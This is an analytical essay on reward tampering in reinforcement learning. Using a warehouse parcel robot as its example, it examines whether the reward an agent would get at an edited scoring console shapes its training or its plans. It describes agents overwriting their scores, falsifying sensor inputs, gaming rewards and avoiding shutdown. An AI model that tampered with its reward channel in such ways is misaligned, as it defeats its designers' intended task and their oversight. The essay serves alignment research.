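# Whether the reward for tampering affects an agent that has never reached its reward channel

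## Reward, reward tampering and the meaning of an unreached state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the largest total of a numerical reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. The hardware and software that compute and deliver the reward, called the reward channel, are often part of the environment, where the agent's actions can affect them. Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent alters its reward channel, which could bring it more reward than doing its task. Many agents never come near their reward channel in training, and researchers disagree about whether the reward that tampering would bring influences such agents.

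### A robot that sorts parcels

Suppose a warehouse robot takes parcels off a conveyor and drops each into one of three bins. A console at the far end of the floor runs the scoring program and stores the score. The program adds 1 when a parcel lands in the right bin, subtracts 1 when it lands in a wrong one, and adds 0 at every other step. The robot could walk to the console, though it never has, and the right keystrokes there would make the program add any number at every step.

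*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook (second edition, 2018), lists four elements of a learning system: a policy, a reward signal, a value function and, in some systems, a model of the environment. The policy determines which action the agent takes in each state, or situation. For the parcel robot, it could be a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. The reward signal is the stream of numbers that the console sends to the learning process. When the robot drops a parcel into the wrong bin and the console sends a −1, the learning algorithm can adjust the network to make the same drop less likely.

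The reward function is different from the reward signal, although people often call both "the reward". The function returns a reward for any state, whether or not the robot has ever been in it. The signal is only a record of what the function returned in the states the robot visited. After a million training steps, the robot has received a million numbers, none of which came from an edited console.

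The return is the total reward from some moment on. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return it can expect from a state. If the robot gets 95 parcels in 100 right, the average reward per parcel is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Ignoring the discount, standing at the conveyor with ten parcels to come has a value of 9, even though the reward at that moment is 0.

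A world model predicts what an action will lead to. Given a state and an action, it might predict the next state and the next reward. An agent with a model can plan, which the textbook defines as choosing what to do by considering possible future situations the agent has not yet experienced. An agent without a model learns only by trial and error.

The textbook also makes an assumption that fails for the parcel robot. Its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step. It places the computation of reward outside the agent because this computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, so an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to change it. The console, however, is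 on the warehouse floor, and the robot can act on it as freely as on the parcels.

### Tampering with the reward function, falsifying its inputs, and gaming it

Designers have a task in mind, and the program on the console is their attempt to write it down. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses separate notation for the two. The implemented reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function running at that moment. The intended reward in the same state is R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* stands for the settings of the intended reward function. The agent receives only the implemented reward. For the parcel robot, the two rewards differ whenever a sender has stuck on the wrong label, because the program compares the label with the bin, while the designers care about where the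 parcel ought to go.

The time index on Θₜ means that it can change, and the agent may cause the change. Only some of these changes count as tampering. In Everitt and colleagues' definition, designers assume that certain conditions will hold, and that the implemented reward function will then match the intended one, either immediately or eventually. Typically, the agent must not interfere with the source code or with the feedback that trains the function. An agent tampers with the reward function when it influences that function by making one of these conditions fail. The robot changes its reward function in a way its designers would welcome if it carries a mislabelled parcel to a supervisor, who then corrects the program. It tampers if it edits the program itself or keeps the supervisor away from the console. In a partly real example from Everitt and colleagues, a bug in some versions of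 Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

Reward function input tampering leaves the program alone and falsifies what goes into it. A reward function works from sensor readings, and it relies on some relationship between those readings and the facts that matter to the task. A little variation in that relationship is harmless, as when a camera turns with the robot's head. It becomes tampering when the agent pushes the relationship outside its intended range. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination and then stopped driving. The parcel robot could do it by taping a copied label over the scanner. (The extreme case is the "delusion box", with which an agent controls everything its reward function takes in.)

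An agent games its reward function when it finds a high reward that the function assigns while running as written and on accurate readings. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) cites a boat-racing program that learned to circle one spot, collecting a stray reward over and over instead of heading for the finish line. The parcel robot would be gaming its reward function if it repeatedly lifted a parcel out of the right bin and dropped it back in, for another +1 each time.

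The border between gaming and tampering is less clear than these examples suggest. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a kind of gaming, since the reward function receives a false input but is itself unchanged. The classification of a trick also depends on what the designers meant to allow and on which part of the environment one calls the reward function, and neither can be determined from the mathematics of states and actions alone. Some writers use "wireheading", a word that comes from experiments with electrodes in the brains of rats, only for tampering with the reward function, while Majha and colleagues also use it for corrupted observations and beliefs. They list overwriting the reward signal as a separate category, in which a cleaning robot might find the memory address that holds its reward and write in the highest value. This is reward function tampering under Everitt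 and colleagues' account, which covers the program's output as well as its code.

### Unreachable, unvisited and visited states

A tampering state is one in which the agent has altered its reward channel or can do so with its next action. The parcel robot is in such a state when it stands at the console keyboard. To determine how the reward there affects the robot, we first need to know whether the robot could reach that state and whether it ever has.

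In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define a state as reachable if it lies on some trajectory that begins in a possible starting state and contains only possible transitions. Any other state is unreachable. For example, if the designers train the robot in a simulator that contains a conveyor and bins but no console, an edited console is unreachable because no sequence of motor commands leads to it. An unvisited state is one that the robot could have reached in training but did not, such as standing at the console across the open floor. Standing beside the conveyor is a visited state, because the robot has stood there thousands of times and its learning algorithm has received the rewards.

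Reachability in this sense depends on the environment, not on the agent's skill. A console behind a keypad lock is reachable if some sequence of button presses opens the door, even if the robot would need centuries of random pressing to find that sequence. The console that is unreachable in the simulator becomes reachable, though still unvisited, when the robot starts work in a real warehouse.

Whether an agent can predict a state is separate from whether it has reached that state. A robot with a good world model may predict what would happen at the console without having gone there, for instance because it has watched a technician use it. A robot with no model can't predict what would happen at the console or with the next parcel, even though it has handled thousands of parcels. An agent may also predict a state but estimate its reward wrongly or not at all.

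How far ahead an agent looks also matters. Majha and colleagues simulated agents on small grids where stepping on one blue tile replaced the agent's reward with the largest number the software could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agents chose their moves by simulating possible futures. They consistently went to the tile when their planning horizon was long enough, but did not always find the opportunity when they had less computing power. The agents knew the layout of these toy worlds from the outset, except for the location of the ordinary reward, so the result is weak evidence about whether a trained network would come to predict such a tile.

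### What the reward at the console could matter to

Asking whether the reward at the console matters to the parcel robot can mean asking whether it affects the best possible policy, the training updates, or the robot's plans. The answers can differ for the same robot at the same time.

The effect of the tampering reward c is easiest to calculate for the best possible policy. Suppose the robot sorts one parcel per time step without mistakes, earning a reward of 1 each time, and γ = 0.99. Sorting for ever then has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the robot instead walks to the console, it goes ten steps without reward, and then the edited program gives it c at every step. That return is 0.99¹⁰ × 100c, or about 90.4c, so tampering is better once c exceeds roughly 1.11. Raising c from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't change the best policy, but raising it to 1,000 changes it from sorting to tampering.

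Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards on unreachable transitions can take any value without changing the trajectories that an optimal policy produces. Rewards in reachable states that the optimal policy does not visit can vary "greatly, but not arbitrarily". As in the case just calculated, a high enough reward makes it optimal to go there, unless a lower reward for leaving the usual states offsets it. With c = 2 the walk is worth about 181, and a single penalty of 81 for leaving the conveyor makes sorting the better choice again. "Visited" in their theorem means visited by an optimal policy, which may differ from what a robot visited in training. They also point out that reinforcement learning in practice is often not guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

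Everitt and colleagues' claim that a standard agent may have an "instrumental goal" to tamper is close to this first meaning. In their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Both conditions can hold for a robot that has never been near the console and has no representation of it. They say that such goals will mainly be relevant to systems capable enough to make use of them, and they decline to say in detail what kind of agent that takes.

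The updates made in training depend on the rewards that the learning process received. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers a trained agent that must choose, in a new situation, between shutting down and carrying on. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent could keep returning to changes none of the rewards received on the training data, so two reward functions that make opposite choices optimal fit the same training record. The paper also argues that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown, but that conclusion needs a further premise about which of the goals consistent with that record the agent ends up with.

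A plan, by contrast, can include states that supplied no training data. If the robot's model predicts that it can reach the console and get a reward of 1,000 per step there, and the robot uses that prediction to choose between routes, then a reward it has never received affects where it walks.

### Changing the reward and looking for a difference

We can test all of these cases by changing the reward at the unvisited state, leaving everything else fixed, and seeing what changes in the agent. Skalse and colleagues call such a change a mask, meaning that the reward may vary on a chosen set of transitions but stays the same on all others. For example, two warehouses could have identical robots, with the same starting network, the same parcels in the same order and the same random numbers in the learning algorithm. Their scoring programs are also the same, except that an edited console would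 give a reward of 0 per step in one warehouse and 1,000 in the other. If the two networks, their value estimates and any plans they produce are identical after training, the reward at the console had no influence on the robot, however well an ideal policy would have done by going there.

In this comparison, "the reward at the console" means the large number that the program would give after the edit, and this is the number the test varies. The original program gives 0 to a robot standing at a keyboard, since no parcel has landed in a bin.

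"Everything else fixed" covers only what does not depend on the reward for tampering. Whatever does depend on it may change too. If the robot can read a file that lists the reward an edited console would give, the file differs between the two warehouses, and the robots may come to differ too, although neither has moved towards the console. If instead both robots have read the same out-of-date manual, which lists the reward as 1,000, both may set off for the console, including the one whose console would give nothing. The actual reward has then made no difference to either robot. Both acted on a predicted reward, and measuring the prediction's effect would require changing the prediction.

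## What training does with the reward of a state never visited

Two warehouses might differ only in the reward a robot gets when the console has been edited. Whether they produce different robots depends on how the learning algorithm gets its rewards. Some algorithms take the whole reward function as an input before they start. Others get only the rewards that follow the agent's own actions, so they cannot use a reward the agent has never received.

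### Expected return as a sum over visits

The expected return of a policy is its return averaged over many runs. We can add up the rewards step by step, or regroup the same sum by what the agent did and where:

J(π) = Σ m(s, a) · R(s, a)

The sum runs over every state s and every action a available there. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and m(s, a) is the average discounted number of times the policy π does so. Taking the action at the first step counts as 1, at the second as γ, at the third as γ², and so on. The discounted state-visitation distribution in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) uses the same weights for states, multiplied by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1.

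The formula shows why the reward at an unreachable state can't affect which policy is best. If a brick wall seals off the console, m is zero there under every policy, so the tampering reward adds nothing to any return. Skalse and colleagues also prove that knowing the exact return of every trajectory the robot could follow would reveal nothing about the rewards on unreachable transitions.

If the robot can reach the console across an open floor, the reward there has zero weight under a policy that keeps the robot at the conveyor and positive weight under one that has it walk over and type. Finding the best policy means comparing all policies, including those no robot has ever followed, so the reward at the console counts in that comparison.

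### Value iteration finds the 100 without a visit

In a simple example, a warehouse robot makes at most two decisions. It first chooses between sorting a parcel, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and walking to the console, which gives 0. At the console, it can overwrite the score for a reward of 100 or leave for a reward of 0, and either choice ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. If the robot walks to the console with probability p and, once there, overwrites the score with probability q, the discounted probability of overwriting is 0.9pq and the expected return is (1 − p) + 90pq. This return is 1 if the robot always sorts and 90 if it always walks to the console and overwrites the score.

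Value iteration is an algorithm that finds the best policy from a complete description of the environment. It keeps a table with one value per state and repeatedly sweeps through it, replacing each value with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any action in that state gives. If all values begin at 0, the first sweep gives the console a value of 100, because overwriting gives a reward of 100, and the start a value of 1, because walking to the console still has a value of 0. In the second sweep, walking has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, which becomes the start's value.

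A longer corridor requires more sweeps, but walking is still worth more than sorting if the console is up to 43 steps away. At a distance of k steps, walking is worth 100 × 0.9ᵏ, compared with 1 for sorting. The algorithm needs the reward for every action in every state and a table of where each action leads, but it doesn't need the robot to move. It uses the tampering reward in the first sweep. If the reward for overwriting is −100 instead, the best choice at the console is to leave, so walking is worth 0 and the algorithm recommends sorting.

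Here too, the best policy changes only when the tampering reward crosses a threshold, but smaller changes in that reward alter other policies computed from the full reward function. Skalse and colleagues also analyse "Boltzmann-rational" policies, which take every action with some probability and better actions with higher probability. With the sharpness parameter set to 1, an agent following such a policy walks to the console 27% of the time if the reward for overwriting is 0 and 48% of the time if it is 1, although sorting is better in both cases.

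### Q-learning has to type before it can learn

Q-learning needs neither of value iteration's two inputs. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe an agent that keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. The number is an estimate of the return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

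Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. All other entries keep their old values.

Suppose that every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. Each time the robot sorts, its estimate for sorting moves halfway to 1, from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Suppose also that it sometimes walks to the console but always leaves without typing. The reward for walking is 0 and the largest entry at the console is 0, so the new estimate for walking is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0. It will still be 0 after a thousand such walks. Although the robot has repeatedly been in a tampering state, one keystroke away from a reward of 100, that reward has not affected any entry in its table.

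The maximum in the formula covers actions that the robot has not taken, including overwriting. Singh et al. class Q-learning as "off-policy" for this reason, meaning that it may update its estimates on the basis of hypothetical actions. But for a hypothetical action, the formula uses the robot's own estimate from the table. The actual reward for overwriting enters as r, and only when the robot overwrites.

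### The same seed with the opposite reward

Suppose we repeat the training with a reward of −100 for overwriting and the same random seed, the number that fixes every chance event in the learning algorithm and the warehouse. Both runs start with the same table, state and random numbers, so both robots choose the same first action. Unless that action is overwriting, they receive the same reward, arrive in the same state and make the same change to the table. The two runs therefore stay identical at every later step until a robot overwrites the score. If neither ever does, every learned number is the same at the end of training. Value iteration, applied to the same two warehouses, gives walking a value of 90 in one and 0 in the other.

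Nothing in this argument is peculiar to Q-learning or to tables. It works for any learner, including a large neural network, whose only contact with the reward function is the stream of rewards it receives. It doesn't strictly need a shared seed either. A proof in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Passive Memory* (2024) compares two environments that differ only in their rewards and measures how far apart the agent's possible histories are in the two. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For the histories it comes to

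Σ E[T(s, a)] · D(s, a)

where E[T(s, a)] is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, and D(s, a) is the divergence between the two environments' rewards for doing so. Suppose that the console's reward is noisy, with a normal distribution around 100 in one warehouse and around −100 in the other, and a standard deviation of 100 in both. Then D is 200²/(2 × 100²) = 2 for overwriting and 0 for everything else. A robot that never overwrites has a total of 0 × 2 = 0. Nobody could tell from its training history, or from anything that the algorithm computed from that history, which of the warehouses it came from.

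*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) gives the corresponding formula for environments that differ in where actions lead. So if the robot never types at the console, training is the same whether typing there would edit the score, sound an alarm or do nothing.

This conclusion rules out the actual reward at the console as a cause of the robot's behaviour, but it leaves open what the robot will do. Two identical robots could both overwrite the score. This could happen with a neural network in place of the table, because the estimates for different states share the same weights, so an update for one state shifts the estimates for others. Suppose that the console has a large display, and that during training the score on it always rose just as the robot received a reward. The network might learn to assign a high value to anything that raises the displayed score, including typing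 in a higher one. If so, it would do this in both warehouses.

The argument also depends on rewards reaching the learner only after its own actions. This condition fails for a planner that runs the reward function's code on imagined states, and for a robot that can read about the console's reward in a file. It also fails if an engineer looks up the console's reward and changes the training schedule because of it.

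### A starting estimate of 150

Q-learning has an estimated value for overwriting before the robot has tried it, but whoever set up the table chose that value. Watkins and Dayan assume that the starting estimates are given. If every entry starts at 150 instead of 0, the robot behaves very differently.

Suppose the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. If it sorts first, it receives a reward of 1, and the estimate for sorting drops to 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 1 = 75.5. The estimate for walking is still 150, so the robot walks in the second episode, and that estimate becomes 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 150) = 142.5. At the console, both actions have an estimate of 150. If the robot leaves, the estimate for leaving falls to 75. In the third episode it walks again, since 142.5 is more than 75.5, and then overwrites the score, since the estimate for that is still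 150. However the ties are broken, the robot overwrites the score by the end of the third episode.

The robot in the other warehouse, where the reward for overwriting is −100, makes the same moves and types the same keys. The two tables first differ after the keystrokes, when the entry for overwriting becomes 125 in the first warehouse and 25 in the second. Both robots went to the console because of the starting estimate of 150, and the actual rewards of 100 and −100 had no influence on that choice.

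Programmers sometimes set an agent's starting estimates too high on purpose. Each action the agent tries then returns less than its estimate, so the agent moves on to actions it has tried less often. A robot that heads for an unexplored console for this reason looks just like a robot that is after the reward there. We could tell the two apart by repeating the training and changing only the reward at the console.

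### Policy gradients and a one-in-a-million episode

A policy gradient method directly adjusts the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected return most steeply. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) gives the update as θ ← θ + η∇J(θ), where η is the step size and the gradient ∇J(θ) is the list of slopes of the expected return with respect to each parameter. By the policy gradient theorem, this gradient is a sum over states, weighted by the same discounted visits.

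Suppose the robot walks to the console with probability one in a thousand and, once there, overwrites the score with probability one in a thousand, so a tampering episode has probability one in a million. The expected return is 0.99909 in the first warehouse, where the reward for overwriting is 100, and 0.99891 in the second, where it is −100. Let one parameter be the log-odds of overwriting. The slope of the expected return with respect to that parameter is about +0.00009 in the first warehouse and −0.00009 in the second. The tampering reward therefore contributes to the expected gradient with a small weight, and its sign determines whether following that gradient makes overwriting more or less likely.

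The robot can't compute this expected gradient, because it doesn't have the reward function. It estimates the gradient from the episodes it has been through. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, takes the actions in an episode, finds the change in the parameters that would make them more likely, and multiplies it by the return. For the parameter that controls overwriting, an episode of sorting contributes 0, since the robot never faced that choice. An episode of walking and leaving also contributes 0, because its return is 0. A tampering episode contributes about 90. The average slope of 0.00009 thus consists of 999,999 zeros and a single 90, and no update contains any part of the 90 until that episode comes up. (Practical versions subtract a baseline from the return, which turns some of the zeros into other numbers. Those numbers don't depend on the console's reward either.)

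If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in each episode, it has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999999^100,000) of tampering at least once in 100,000 episodes, and a 63% chance in a million. The 9.5% also limits how much the tampering reward can matter across many 100,000-episode training runs. If we pair runs from the two warehouses by seed, the robots are identical in 90.5% of the pairs. So no trait of the trained robot, such as a habit of walking to the console, can be more than 9.5 percentage points more common in one warehouse than in the other.

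These figures assume that the probability of tampering stays the same during training, but it will probably fall, because every parcel that earns a reward makes sorting more likely and walking less likely. If the probability halves every 100,000 episodes, the expected number of tampering episodes is about 0.14, however long the training lasts, and the robot has an 87% chance of never tampering.

Exact gradients wouldn't take this robot straight to the console either. As long as it overwrites only once in a thousand visits, a walk is worth 0.09 on average and sorting is worth 1, so the gradient lowers the probability of walking. Walking becomes the better choice once the robot would overwrite on more than one visit in 90. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes a related difficulty. Gradients can become vanishingly small when a policy is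 nearly deterministic but not yet the best one, as with a robot that almost always sorts.

### The condition in the convergence theorems

People often describe reinforcement learning as a search for the policy with the highest return, and some algorithms have been proven to find it. Watkins and Dayan prove that the Q-table converges, with probability 1, to the true values under the best policy. The proof requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace and, most importantly, that the robot try every action in every state infinitely many times. Watkins and Dayan admit that this last requirement "may be considered a strong condition", but add that when chance affects outcomes, no method could guarantee the best policy under a weaker condition.

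Their proof uses a card game that makes the role of this condition easy to see. Each card records one step of the robot's experience: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate. The cards lie in a pile with the latest on top, and the bottom card holds the starting estimates. To take an action, a player looks down the pile for the first card with the current state and chosen action, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads is the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards underneath. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting estimate for that state and action, and the game ends.

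Watkins and Dayan prove that each entry in the Q-table equals the best return a player could get in this game. As the pile grows, the game comes to resemble the real environment, provided every action keeps appearing on new cards. Overwriting appears on none of the parcel robot's cards, so a player who tries it goes through the whole pile to the bottom card and collects the starting estimate, whether that was 0 or 150.

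An agent can meet the condition by occasionally acting at random. The lecture notes *Q-Learning* state a version of the same theorem in which it is enough for the exploring agent to take every action in every state with some positive long-run frequency. In the two-decision warehouse, a robot that made one choice in ten at random would soon overwrite the score. But if reaching a real console and editing the program took ten particular actions in a row, and the robot picked each with probability 0.05, it would succeed by chance about once in ten trillion attempts. The theorem would still hold for this robot, but no one could run the training long enough to see the result.

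Policy gradient methods have a similar requirement. Agarwal and colleagues bound the time that several of them need, assuming exact gradients. For ordinary, first-order methods, the bound grows with the share of time that the best policy spends in a state divided by the probability that training starts there. If every episode starts at the conveyor, the denominator of this ratio is zero for the console. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* uses a measure of mismatch that is likewise finite only if one distribution covers every state that the other does. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that first-order methods can't avoid depending on the ratio. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each step, avoids this, but their result again assumes exact gradients, which the robot couldn't compute without knowing the console's reward.

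Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that real agents don't meet the condition at all. He imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration would pass the drug's high value back from place to place until the best action was to set off and take it. People's learning doesn't force them to do this, since they can go through life without trying the drug. Turner expects the same of AI systems because one that tried every action at least once "would quickly kill itself". He concludes that designers won't build agents that explore this way, so the agents won't be made to try wireheading and the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little". In a 2023 note, he limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods.

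The argument is convincing for a robot that can fall down a flight of stairs. It seems weaker for a program that trains in a simulator, because the simulator can restart after every disaster and the program might find a short route to the scoring code by luck. Turner accepts that an accidental visit matters. He considers an agent that hits its reward button early in training, and he advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can model what pressing the button would do to it. His argument also removes a reason to expect tampering but doesn't give a reason to rule it out. An agent that isn't guaranteed to find the best policy might still reach the console for another reason, as the robot with the starting estimate of 150 did.

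In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that incomplete exploration does much to keep an agent pursuing its task. He argues that an agent can learn to pursue reward instead of the task without going anywhere unusual, unless the two coincide perfectly in practice. For the parcel robot they differ at every mislabelled parcel, where it gains 1 for following the label and loses 1 for taking the parcel to its proper bin. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replies that an agent's first few experiences may fit both aims equally well, so it could come to want either. Richard Ngo adds that an agent with incomplete exploration may learn goals other than reward before its training converges. They disagree about what an agent will learn from the rewards it has received, which doesn't affect the same-seed argument. If Christiano is right, the robot may learn from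 mislabelled parcels to pursue reward in general and later apply this at the console, but it would still have learned it from the parcels.

### Frozen policies and hypothetical rewards

Designers often freeze a policy after training so no further reward can change it. Suppose they freeze the parcel robot, which has never overwritten the score, and put it to work in a new warehouse. On the first day it walks to the console and overwrites the score. Alignment researchers would want to know whether this is outer misalignment, in which the designers chose the wrong reward function, or inner misalignment, in which the policy learned to aim at something else.

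Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, begins with a definition that depends on how the original reward function scores the bad behaviour in the new environment. A high score makes the failure outer, and a low score makes it inner. Applied to the console, this gives an odd result. The failure is outer if overwriting pays 100 and inner if it costs 100, although by the same-seed argument the robot has exactly the same weights in both cases. (Ngo himself puts reward tampering in a third category, in part because a reward function may score the same behaviour very differently before and after the tampering.)

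He then gives a second definition, based on causes. Nobody trains the policy in the new environment, so its behaviour there depends on the rewards it received in training and how it generalises from them, not on how the reward function would score that environment. Ngo suggests asking how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. The rewards were at fault if correcting a few of them would have been enough, whereas the fault lies in how the policy generalises if it would have misbehaved under almost any rewards.

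A frozen policy does not change even when the agent visits the state. The robot could overwrite the score a thousand times, receive 100 each time, and be no more likely to do it again, because no algorithm uses those rewards to update the policy. The reward could affect the robot only as an observation, for instance if the robot can see the number on the display. If the robot keeps learning while it works, however, the first overwriting changes the policy.

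The same issue came up in a 2023 online discussion about whether the labels "outer" and "inner" are useful for classifying failures. The original poster objected that we don't know what rewards the designers would have given in situations that never arose in training, so anyone applying the labels must first decide what those rewards would have been. One commenter replied that we often do know, because we can run the reward function on the new situation or ask the people who gave the feedback. The commenter objected instead that such a hypothetical reward has no causal influence on the final model, and so is no basis for classifying what the model does. The original poster agreed that this was another good reason for scepticism.

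The commenter's claim is right for any model that learned only from rewards it received, which is the case the same-seed argument covers. But it isn't true of hypothetical rewards in general. In the two-decision warehouse, value iteration uses only hypothetical rewards, and the reward of 100 at the console determines which policy it produces.

According to the post, if the designers' feedback would be wrong only in situations that never occur in training, correcting it there gives them the same system as before. An example is an engineer who notices that an edited console would give a reward of 100 and changes the program to make that reward −100. A robot that learns only from experience has to encounter the new reward before the change can affect it. The engineer could arrange this by starting some training episodes at the keyboard and letting the robot overwrite the score and receive −100.

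## How an agent can aim at a tampering state it has only predicted

A parcel robot that has never typed at the console can't have learned from the reward there, but it may still walk over and type because it predicts a high reward. The prediction could come from the scoring program, from a world model fitted to past rewards, from a general habit of pursuing reward, or from texts about reward tampering. Only a robot that bases its prediction on the scoring program responds to the true reward at the console. In the other cases, robots in two warehouses that differ only in that reward make the same prediction, and both set off.

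### Running the scoring program on imagined states

Suppose engineers give the robot a copy of the console's software and an accurate simulator of the warehouse. Before each move, the robot tries thousands of plans in the simulator, runs the software on every state along the way, and picks the plan with the highest total reward. One plan is to walk to the console and edit the software. To score this plan, the robot simulates the keystrokes, then runs the edited software on the states that follow.

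In one warehouse, the edited program returns 1,000 per step. In the other, the console has a lock that sets every later reward to 0 once anyone changes the code. If the walk takes ten steps and the robot plans 1,000 steps ahead, tampering has a total of 990,000 in the first warehouse and 0 in the second, while sorting has a total of 1,000 in both. The first robot sets off and the second stays at the conveyor. Neither has ever been near the console, so here the reward at an unvisited state does influence the agent. Value iteration uses such rewards too, though it works out a whole policy in advance. (Designers could instead have the robot score every imagined state with the program running now. The edit would then gain it nothing in either warehouse.)

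Board games allow this kind of planning because the rules are known. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo judged positions partly by playing imagined games to the end and checking who had won. AI safety researcher Michael Cohen points out in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*) that nobody has a program for the real world, so an agent that works there has to learn what its actions lead to.

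Even an agent with access to its reward code may not use it for planning. In an actor-critic system, one part chooses actions and another, the critic, is a learned value function. *Reward Function Design* explains that such systems generally judge elaborate plans with the critic, not with the true reward function. Training brings the critic closer to the true reward, but the two differ in unfamiliar situations, and an inventive plan is likely to lead to one. A critic that has never received the console's reward gives the walk there the same score in both warehouses.

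### Two explanations for the same rewards

A robot that can't run the scoring program can learn to predict its rewards from experience. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that this gives an advanced agent a reason to tamper, even if every past reward was what its designers intended. The agent has to find out what produces its reward, and it chooses the actions it predicts will bring the most reward over a long future.

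Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is never wrong, so the designers don't risk writing a bad reward function. They point a camera at the box, and software reads the number in the image and sends it to the agent as its reward. Some physical process has to carry the number to the agent, because nobody knows how to turn the sentence "make the world better" into a program that picks actions accordingly.

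The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. The proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have been the same at every step, and both hypotheses fit the record perfectly. Bayes' rule gives their relative probability after any amount of data:

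P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = [P(data | proximal) / P(data | distal)] × [P(proximal) / P(distal)]

The ratio in the first bracket stays at 1 no matter how many steps the agent takes, so this kind of training can't move the agent's relative confidence in the two hypotheses from where it started. For the parcel robot, the distal hypothesis would be that it gets a reward for putting parcels in the right bins, and the proximal hypothesis would be that its reward is whatever number the console outputs.

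The agent could test the distal hypothesis against the proximal one with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The camera sees the sheet, so the agent receives 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment can refute the proximal hypothesis, because the agent only receives the reward that comes through the camera. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and "no observation can refute that".

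### When the test is worth its cost

Suppose the agent can't raise the number on the box above 0.6 by honest work. Testing the proximal hypothesis with the sheet of paper takes one step, so the agent loses at most that step's reward of 0.6. The hypothesis has probability p, and if it is true, the agent can collect 1 instead of 0.6 at each of the N steps that remain. The expected gain is 0.4pN, so the test is worthwhile if pN is more than 1.5.

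In Cohen's example, testing would be pointless because one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards, so pN is about five billionths. With p = 0.01, however, the test is worthwhile over a horizon of 150 steps. With p at one in a million, the horizon must be 1.5 million steps, which an agent that acts ten times a second completes in under two days.

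Now suppose that a second agent has the same history, but its designers have added a circuit that sets the reward to 0 whenever something covers the box. The agent has never triggered the circuit and doesn't know about it. Both agents have the same data, the same two hypotheses and the same value of pN, so they both hold up the sheet. This experiment is each agent's first visit to a tampering state, and a prediction was enough to bring it there. The true reward for covering the box had no influence on either decision. It matters one step later, when the first agent receives 1 and has good reason to continue, while the second receives 0 and has to reconsider.

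### The assumptions about the agent

Cohen and his co-authors make six assumptions. The agent first has to think of the proximal hypothesis, so they assume that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns reward in each game, test its guesses, and use its remaining turns to exploit what it found.

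Critics object that a capable agent may never ask where its reward comes from, because it may be trying to achieve something else. A person starting a new game has some idea of what counts as success and works from there. Cohen replies that if reward measures success, looking for the source of success amounts to looking for the source of reward. An agent that finds this strategy useful in new games would consider it elsewhere and discover that it works there too. He accepts that an agent could play superhuman chess by trying to win, without thinking about reward.

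His reply is convincing for an agent whose program selects actions by predicted reward, which is the kind of agent the argument is about. It is less convincing for a trained network, which might look for the source of reward in a new game but not at a conveyor where it already knows its job. The network would have to try reward-seeking there before it could discover that this works better.

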